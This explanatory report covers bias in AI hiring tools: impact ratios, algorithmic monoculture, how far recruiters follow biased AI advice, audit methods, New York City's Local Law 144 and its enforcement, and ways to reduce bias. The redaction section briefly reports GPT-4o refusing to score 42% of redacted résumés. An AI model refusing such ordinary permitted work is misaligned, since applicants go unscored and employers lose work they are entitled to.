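The ratio falls because a normal curve thins out faster the further the cut-off is from its centre. With these same scores, the employer satisfies the four-fifths rule if it passes more than about 36% of group A and fails it if it passes fewer.

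The invented employer has 600 applicants from A and 400 from B. With these curves, it would fill its 100 interview places with about 68 people from A and 32 from B, an impact ratio of about 0.7. If the recruiter read only the first ten applications, about seven would be from A and three from B, a ratio of just under 0.6.

Real scores rarely follow a perfect normal curve, so the employer has to count who passes at each possible cut-off.

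### Repeated rejection by the same model

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another, but this helps only if the second employer doesn't make the same mistake. If a parser loses the applicant's employment dates, every employer that uses that parser will make the same error.

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with a region that grows a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) describes a common concern that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of the market. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same individuals or groups receive bad outcomes from every decision-maker. In tests on fairness benchmarks, sharing training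 data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups.

Buying screening tools from different companies may not help much, because different language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

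Kim and colleagues had 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Being from the same company raised the correlation by only 0.02, which could be chance. The 0.65 figure probably overstates how much the models share mistakes, because an odd human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

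They then simulated up to 20 employers with the same job description, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model, they would reject the same 75%. If each ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of the 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% still got no interview.

That 20% includes people unsuited to the job. Competent recruiters would also have agreed on rejecting many of them, so random ranking is too generous a baseline. Bone and colleagues' comparison has the same problem. The share of applicants whom at least nine of their ten models usually turned down rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after post-training, mainly because the models agreed more about qualifications. Shared demographic preferences increased much less, but they made the exclusion unequal, with rates ranging from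 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, gender and age.

How much agreement counts as excessive is partly the analyst's choice. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear when the analyst makes different choices, including what level of agreement to expect.

### Whether a shared model leaves more people without jobs

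*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that shared models don't increase the number of people without work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, whether the employers use one ranking or 90 different ones. An applicant who comes second on a shared ranking misses the first job but gets the next. With 90 different rankings, an applicant whom every employer ranks second could get no job if each employer ranks a different person first.

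Kim and colleagues' own market simulation supports part of this argument. They gave each employer one job and let each applicant accept only one offer. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But applying widely helped the other applicants less under a shared model. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when employers ranked at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

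Hedden and Raghavan's argument is convincing about the total number of jobless people if the number of jobs stays fixed, but it is less reassuring for an individual whom the shared model misjudges. If employers keep using the same ranking as jobs open up, the same ten people can miss out each time, while different rankings would spread the losses. Hedden and Raghavan also accept that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole group if every available model is extremely biased against some group. No study described here found bias that extreme, but all ten of Bone and colleagues' post-trained models favoured younger applicants.

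### Whether employers' own settings prevent it

Employers configure their tools differently, as Workday says its customers do. One may require a degree that another doesn't, and two employers with the same scores may choose different cut-offs. These differences make it less likely that every employer will reject the same applicant, but some matter more than others. If a misreading lowers the clerk's score from 80 to 50, the clerk will be rejected whether the cut-off is 60, 65 or 70. Different criteria or training data are more likely to change the outcome.

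The pymetrics records are the best field evidence on this question. Pymetrics trained a model for each client's role, using the game results of at least 50 current employees as positive examples. Applicants' results stayed on file for 330 days, so when someone applied to several employers in that time, different models usually scored the same results. In 42 cases, however, different employers used the same model.

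Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the 2022 field experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which repeated rejection was no more common than it would be if employers decided independently. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of using one vendor. The fictitious applicants in that experiment had résumés designed to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on who was weak. The real applicants to pymetrics's clients differed in ways that separate vendors might also have noticed.

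Separate models did give applicants some protection against being rejected everywhere. The researchers used 495 models to score 939 randomly chosen applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and when the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants, it took 25 applications to reduce the chance of universal rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

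The gap in recommendation rates between groups also varied by model. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with enough data, 10.6% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. The customer's configuration can therefore create a disparity that doesn't appear in the vendor's overall figures.

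### What a recruiter can correct

A recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't help applicants who were left off it, though employers often describe human review as the safeguard against biased software. Suppose the invented employer's recruiter receives the 68 applicants from group A and 32 from group B, and chooses 20 without bias. On average, about 14 will be from A and six from B, so the impact ratio remains about 0.7. To equalize overall selection rates, the recruiter would have to choose 25% of the shortlisted applicants from B and 18% of those from A. Choosing applicants at different rates because of their group would be disparate treatment.

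The recruiter may also follow the software's advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people recruited online in the United States chose applicants for 16 occupations. Each task showed five men's résumés, and participants had four minutes to pick three. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any task in which a participant chose him. Each remaining choice therefore included either two white candidates and one non-white candidate, or the reverse.

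Participants first chose without advice, then completed three tasks with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced in one task, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The researchers based the moderate bias on the embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had tested. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated share of choices that included two white candidates, based on 1,526 tasks.

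| Recommendations | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did when its bias was moderate. They resisted severe bias slightly, but still followed the AI in roughly 85% to 91% of choices.

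These figures are not selection rates. Participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, so even someone who always followed the severe advice would have chosen one from the other group. When 90% of choices included two white candidates, participants selected about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58.

In some conditions, participants who called the AI's recommendations poor still changed their choices substantially in response to them. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference to the AI's influence.

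The one intervention with a possible benefit was an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Taking it before choosing candidates shifted choices by about 13% towards those who didn't fit the stereotype for the job. The overall interaction was significant, but none of the direct comparisons were. The analysis shows that the test changed which candidates people chose for high- and low-paid jobs, but not that it made them less likely to follow the AI.

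The experiment shows that advice can create a racial preference in people who showed little without it. It is weaker evidence that recruiters would accept a bad recommendation. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Most participants weren't professional recruiters. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to obtain.

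In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination. The model's choices also swayed screeners in Cowgill's field experiment, although those choices were mostly good.

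### Evidence from recruiters at work

A more favourable result comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about vacancies. In 2023 it added a list of 100 recommended candidates for each job, which recruiters can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs from the following 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

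They compared women's chance of being contacted with men's, among all the available CVs. To see which candidates the software alone would have selected, they took as many from the top of its list as the recruiter had contacted.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

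The difference between the last two rows is weak evidence that the software improved recruiters' decisions. Recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on the industry and how hard the job seemed, so the two sets of jobs may have differed. A fairer comparison uses only the jobs where recruiters looked at the list. For those jobs, the software's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.71, while the people recruiters contacted gave 0.85. The ratio was 0.79 for contacts from the list and 0.88 for those recruiters found by searching afterwards.

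These ratios don't measure discrimination directly, because they cover every available CV, whether or not the person suited the job. But the software and the recruiters were filling the same vacancies, so the recruiters did reduce the gap between women and men.

The Jobindex recruiters' working conditions probably helped. Jobindex hides names, photographs, birth dates and gender. Its recruiters see an average of about 106 candidates per job, either on the recommended list or in their own searches, so they could find people the software had ranked low or left out. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment saw names and racial affiliations, and had only five candidates to choose from.

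An employer can give its recruiters some of the same independence by mixing a random sample of low-ranked applications with the top ones and hiding the scores until the recruiters have decided. If they then choose many of the low-ranked applicants, the ranking is screening out people the employer would want to interview.

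## Auditing a screening system

An employer can check whether its ranking makes mistakes by adding low-ranked applications to the lists its recruiters review. This doesn't show whether the mistakes fall more heavily on one group. An outcome audit can be used to check for that pattern among real applicants, and a name-swap test to measure the effect of changing only the name. Neither method measures whether the score predicts job performance, so the employer has to check that separately.

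| Check | Data needed | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome audit | Each applicant's group and result at each step | A disparity among real applicants, whatever its cause | The cause, and people who never applied |
| Name-swap test | Test résumés, lists of names and access to the system | An effect of the name itself | Proxies elsewhere in the résumé |
| Performance check | Scores and later job performance | Whether the score predicts good work | People the employer didn't hire |

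### The outcome audit

The auditor chooses a job, a period and the steps to measure, then finds out which group each applicant belongs to. For each step, the auditor counts how many people from each group entered and how many passed, and calculates the selection rates and impact ratios.

The auditor next estimates how easily chance could have produced the gap. The hypothetical employer interviewed 72 of 600 applicants from group A and 28 of 400 from group B. If the system had ignored group membership, a gap of five percentage points or more would occur about 1% of the time. A smaller employer that interviewed 7 of 60 applicants from group A and 3 of 40 from group B would have a similar ratio, 0.64, but chance alone would often produce a gap that size. With hundreds of thousands of applicants, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so an audit should report both the ratio and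 its uncertainty.

If the gap is real, the auditor looks for its source by comparing applicants who meet the same requirements. If the gap disappears among applicants with two years of payroll experience, for example, the experience requirement accounts for it, and the employer has to ask whether the job needs that much experience.

### The name-swap test

For a name-swap test, the auditor needs résumés of varying quality, including many near the cut-off, because a résumé that always passes or always fails can't reveal a preference. The auditor also needs many names for each group, all about equally common. The auditor submits the files the way an applicant would, so that the test includes the parser. The auditor also swaps names within each group to measure how much the system's results vary when the group stays the same.

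Suppose the auditor submits 1,000 résumés, each under one name from group A and one from group B.

| | Passes with group B's name | Fails with group B's name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with group A's name | 280 | 30 |
| Fails with group A's name | 14 | 676 |

Group A's names pass 310 times and group B's 294 times, a callback gap of 1.6 points. In 956 pairs the name made no difference to the result, so they don't show which name the system prefers. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 44. If the system had no preference, about 22 of them would go each way. The statistic is:

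(|30 − 14| − 1)² ÷ (30 + 14) = 15² ÷ 44 = 5.1

Subtracting 1 adjusts for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Without a real preference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this result is significant at the 5% level. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 310 passes with 294 would find no significant difference, because differences between the résumés affect the results far more than the names do.

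If a test of 300 pairs has 13 with different outcomes, split 9 and 4, the gap is about as large, at 1.7 points, but the statistic is only 4² ÷ 13 = 1.2. The test is too small for this result to show that the system is fair. The auditor would need about 1,400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the larger test.

McNemar's test also assumes the pairs are independent. If the auditor makes 1,000 pairs from 50 résumés and 20 pairs of names, one odd name affects 50 results, and the test will overstate the evidence. If the system deletes names before scoring, the auditor has to swap other signals.

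### Repeated tests and combined groups

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which sets a threshold of 0.25% for each. The split of 30 and 14 would no longer meet the threshold, because chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2.4% of the time. Since this correction also hides real gaps, the auditor should choose one or two main comparisons before seeing the data and use the others to decide what to test next.

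Repeated analysis can also make a biased system look fair. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or model with the most flattering results. An employer can guard against this by choosing which period and jobs to audit before the analysis begins.

Combining jobs can create a disparity that exists in none of them. Suppose the invented employer has two vacancies and fills its 100 interview places like this:

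| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 70 of 500 (14%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 1.00 |
| Warehouse worker | 4 of 100 (4%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 74 of 600 (12.3%) | 26 of 400 (6.5%) | 0.53 |

For each job, the system selects the same share of both groups. The combined ratio is low because most of group B applied for the job with fewer interviews per applicant. Combining jobs can also hide a disparity if one job favours group A and another favours group B. The auditor should therefore calculate the gap for each job before averaging. Similarly, a single result for all Black applicants can hide opposite results for Black men and Black women, as it did with GPT-3.5.

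### Missing demographic data

Many applicants don't answer questions about race or sex. Suppose an employer knows which group each of 1,000 applicants belongs to, and the system selects 60 of 600 from group A and 36 of 400 from group B. Group B's selection rate is then 0.90 times group A's. Another 100 applicants gave no answer, and the system selected ten of them. If those ten all belonged to group A and the other 90 to group B, the true ratio would be 0.64. If the ten belonged to group B and the 90 to group A, group B would have the higher selection rate. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the result depends on applicants the audit left out.

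An auditor could guess each person's group from their name, but wrong guesses make the groups' selection rates look more alike. Suppose the true rates are 12% and 7%, and a fifth of the people in each guessed group belong to the other one. The measured rates will be 11% and 8%, which raises the impact ratio from 0.58 to 0.73.

### Planting a known bias

If a test finds no bias, the auditor needs to know whether it could have detected any. One way to check is to make several hundred copies of the results, change a known share of decisions in each to disadvantage one group, and rerun the analysis on every copy. With 1,000 pairs and a planted gap like the one in the McNemar example, the test would detect the gap in only about six out of ten copies. Vohra and Ravikiran's planted disparities served the same purpose.

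Changing the results tests only the statistical analysis. To test the whole system, the auditor can remove a required qualification from every résumé with a group B name and submit the files again. If the pass rates don't change, the system may not be reading the files properly, or its score may not depend on that qualification. *Minimal But Conditional* notes that studies of hiring bias rarely confirm that their method can detect bias.

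### Whether the score predicts good work

Neither the outcome audit nor the name-swap test shows whether a score is related to the job. A program that gave every applicant a random number would pass both, except for occasional chance failures, but it would be useless for hiring. An employer whose system has an adverse impact needs separate evidence that the score is job-related.

To get that evidence, the employer compares applicants' scores with a later measure of their work, such as ratings from supervisors who haven't seen the scores. But only people who were hired have ratings, and most of them scored well. Suppose scores and performance follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants. If the employer hires the top 10% by score, the correlation among those hired will be only about 0.23. With fewer than about 70 hires, the employer would probably fail to detect a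 correlation that weak. Including people whom recruiters hired despite low scores widens the range of scores and makes the correlation easier to detect.

The employer should also compare how scores relate to job performance in each group. If people from group B who scored 60 work as well as people from group A who scored 70, the score underrates group B, and a single cut-off will reject some of group B's better applicants.

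### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) made the city the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. Enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job based in the city only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

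The required audit is a simple calculation of outcomes. If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The auditor must report these rates and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

Using the median score as the cutoff makes a tool look fairer than it is when an employer interviews only a small share of applicants. In the earlier example, where average scores were 0.2 standard deviations apart, the invented employer's audit would show a ratio of about 0.85, but its actual ratio after interviewing the top 100 of 1,000 applicants would be about 0.7.

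The law also doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit under it wouldn't reveal a rule like iTutorGroup's. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), lets the auditor omit any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The statistical reason is that chance can distort the selection rate of a small group. In a sample of 1,000, such a category has fewer than 20 people. With 20 people and a fair selection rate of 10%, there is a 39% chance that the tool would select one or none of them. But the omission also removes the groups that least is known about, often Indigenous applicants. The auditor must report the number of people whose group is unknown and may not guess their group.

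Software that searches a résumé database for people to invite is also exempt, because those people haven't applied. Tools that don't "substantially assist or replace" human discretion are exempt too. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The same software may therefore require an audit at one employer but not at another that uses it slightly differently.

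The auditor should normally use data from real applicants, but can pool the records of several employers, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The city doesn't define "statistically significant" or set requirements for the test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer whose audit shows a low ratio can keep using the tool under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

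### How few employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted the employers. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

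The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover them, or might have put their report where nobody could find it. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published report is violating the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

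Some employers may have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports (2.3%) were below 0.8, although the study also says that 96% were above that threshold, which doesn't quite match. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Lawyers may advise against publishing because a ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer, and the fine for not publishing may seem the smaller risk.

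### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the nine low ratios out of 386, because a full audit can report up to 23 ratios. If each had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one ratio that low. Some of the low ratios may therefore be due to chance in small groups. The law doesn't require a significance test that would identify them.

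Missing data were a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them all. On that assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they divided the unknown applicants among the groups in proportion to the known ones. The first estimate is deliberately extreme, partly because the published summaries don't have to include the number of unknown applicants the tool selected. An auditor who has that number can calculate a narrower range.

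About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so their audits did not measure how the tool treats real people. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have posted some identical audit results for tools from the vendor HireVue. That may be legal if the employers contributed to a shared dataset, but a job seeker reading JetBlue's audit can't tell how the tool treated JetBlue's applicants. The researchers also found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year an employer uses the tool.

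Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, identify data reliability and the choice of demographic groups as challenges for such laws. Their company, Eticas, sells software for these audits.

### Enforcement before and after the Comptroller's audit

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the task (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). It had also received few complaints.

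In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. One reason may be that complaints didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% went to the wrong place, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

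The department had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies published the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits.

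The department responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better handling of complaints and more technical help from other city staff. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that does not depend on complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. These refusals matter because applicants seldom know which software rejected them and so have little basis for a complaint.

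Employers' duties under the law didn't change in 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), published in August, lists the same annual audit, published summary and notice. The department, however, has a new head, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official appointed by the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws.

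It is too early to say whether this will lead to more cases about hiring tools. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described early cases, which concerned matters such as delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' fees. In May, a city council bill proposed a separate office to receive complaints about AI. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't amend the audit law.

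### Who controlled three other audits

An audit's value also depends on who chose the question, supplied the data and decided what to publish. The three examples below are a university team's audit of pymetrics, a British regulator's audits of recruitment tools, and the software company Eightfold's comparison of its own model with language models. In all three, the companies under examination supplied the data, but who controlled the question and the publication varied.

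| | Question | Data | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pymetrics | Agreed between the company and the researchers | From the company | Joint paper |
| British regulator | Chosen by the regulator | From the companies it audited | Regulator's summary, without company names |
| Eightfold | Chosen by the company | From the company | Company's own paper |

Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its game-based screening tool. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson et al., 2021), written by four university researchers and four pymetrics employees, reports the results. The university team had access to the company's source code, which outsiders rarely get, and confirmed that the software tested models against the four-fifths rule, as the company said. The question was narrow, because a model can pass such a test before release and still produce a disparity among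 the people who later apply. Bommasani and colleagues found such disparities for some positions in the company's records.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited providers of AI recruitment tools with their consent and published a summary in November 2024. The office made nearly 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The audits examined how companies collected and used personal data, which an impact ratio can't show. Because the summary didn't name the companies, an employer couldn't use it to choose between products.

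*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared Eightfold's Match Score model with nine language models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Eightfold controlled every part of the comparison. Everyone who wrote the paper worked for the company, and its parser removed names and other personal details before the test. Match Score predicted which candidates had succeeded in the hiring process with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 for the best language models. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809.

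The table shows the share of some groups that scored at or above each model's median.

| | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |
| Hispanic | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Native American | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |

The language models' low ratios came largely from their high scores for Asian candidates. Comparing only Black and white candidates gives a ratio of 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the disparities to bias in the language models, but an outcome audit can't separate bias from differences in qualifications. The cut-off was also lenient, with about two-thirds of candidates passing under GPT-4o, so the ratios don't show what would happen if an employer interviewed only the top tenth.

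The accuracy comparison probably favoured Match Score too. The data came from the company's own bias audit, so the employers had probably been using Match Score when deciding whom to advance. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners agreed with a model much more often when they knew its choices. If Eightfold's customers did the same, Match Score would have influenced the outcomes it was later tested on, an advantage the language models didn't have. Those outcomes were interviews, offers and hires, so even an AUC of 0.85 measures how well the model predicts employers' decisions, not job performance.

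## Ways to reduce bias and what they cost

An employer whose audit finds a disparity can act at any stage, from changing the labels used to train the model to reordering the final list of candidates. Later changes are generally easier to add to an existing system, but in the United States they are also more likely to break the law.

### Correcting the labels

In the earlier example of biased recruiters, a model trained to predict "hired" gave women an average score 0.7 times that of equally qualified men. The remedy is to have reviewers judge the old applications without seeing the applicant's gender or the original decision, then train the model to predict "judged qualified" instead. If the reviewers judge correctly, 30% of each group get a positive label and the two groups' average scores are equal.

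The main drawback is the labour. Reviewing all 20,000 applications at five minutes each would take nearly 1,700 hours. A sample of 2,000 would take a tenth of that but give the model much less to learn from. The reviewers may also share the recruiters' habits. If they overlook 10% of the qualified women and none of the qualified men, the ratio rises only to 0.9.

### Redaction

Redaction follows the example of orchestras that audition musicians behind a curtain. Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) cites a study that attributes about a third of the increase in women's positions in major orchestras to blind auditions. Some orchestras also lay carpet or ask players to take off their shoes, because the sound of heels can reveal that a player is a woman. Résumés likewise contain many proxies for redacted information, and a model is much better than a panel of judges at detecting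 them.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested name redaction on 60 real résumés converted into the standard Japanese format. Five language models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 men's and 12 women's names. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. When a program replaced every name with a placeholder, the gap almost disappeared.

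That result follows from the test's design, because the names were the only difference between the versions and removing them gave the model the same text twice. The test therefore can't show how well redaction works on real résumés, where proxies remain after the names are removed.

GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted applications, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety training. An employer that redacts names has to track such refusals, or some applicants will end up without a score. The other four models gave different scores to identical text about one time in six, even at the setting that should make scores vary least.

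### Penalising group differences in training

A developer can also change what the training program tries to achieve. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise prediction errors. The alternative minimises a sum:

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how much extra error the developer will accept for a smaller difference. The difference might be the gap in selection rates, and Bent points out that a developer could build the four-fifths rule directly into this step. In another version, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's internal numbers, and training penalizes the first model whenever the prediction is right. Either way, the developer needs to know each past applicant's group, but the finished model doesn't require a new applicant's group.

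The developer has to choose which difference to penalise, because reducing one can increase another. Suppose 300 of the invented employer's 600 applicants from group A are qualified, and 100 of its 400 applicants from group B are. There are 100 interview places, and the screener never picks an unqualified person.

| Goal | Places for A | Places for B | Qualified applicants chosen | Impact ratio |
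|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 60 | 40 | 20% of A, 40% of B | 1.00 |
| Equal chances for qualified applicants | 75 | 25 | 25% of each | 0.50 |

No choice of 100 people meets both goals. A third approach, individual fairness, requires the model to give similar scores to similar applicants. Someone then has to define "similar", and a definition that includes an unbroken work history reintroduces the proxy.

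According to Bent, any such constraint necessarily reduces accuracy, because the model can no longer use every feature purely to improve its predictions. But developers measure accuracy against the labels, and in the example of biased recruiters, the labels wrongly record 450 women as failures. A model that scored those women fairly would seem less accurate even though it judged qualifications better. An employer should therefore measure any loss of accuracy on applications that reviewers have judged blind.

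It is hard to find out which vendors use these methods. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a survey of public statements by 18 companies that sold algorithmic hiring assessments. The companies rarely disclosed how they tried to make their assessments unbiased.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to try to reduce bias in a language model screener is to tell it to be fair. Two papers from 2026 tested this for gender bias, and neither found that it worked reliably.

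Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, told models to act as a hiring manager and asked whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary they would offer. They used 120 real résumés from 24 fields. The paper grew out of a 2024 thesis, so it covers older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, an early Gemini and a small Mistral model). Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, although most of them offered women lower salaries.

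The researchers tried asking the model to give reasons and telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. They tested these additions to the prompt separately and together. Neither consistently reduced the differences between genders, and sometimes the differences grew. Under one of these prompts, a Llama 2 model was up to three times as likely to hire women as men. With GPT-3.5 and the plain prompt, chance would have produced a gender gap like the one observed about 1% of the time. With the diversity statement added, chance was no longer a credible explanation for the gap.

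Asking for reasons also made the models stricter, cutting the rate of hiring by 15% to 40%. An employer that adds such a line to its prompt has to lower its cut-off or expect a shorter list. The paper's count of prompts that "succeeded" is rough because it defines bias through p-values, which depend on both the size of a difference and how certain it is.

Hoffstedde and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They instructed the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. Women's advantage fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that the instruction did not meaningfully reduce the gap, but the margin of error allows for a reduction of up to about 40%. They tried only one wording.

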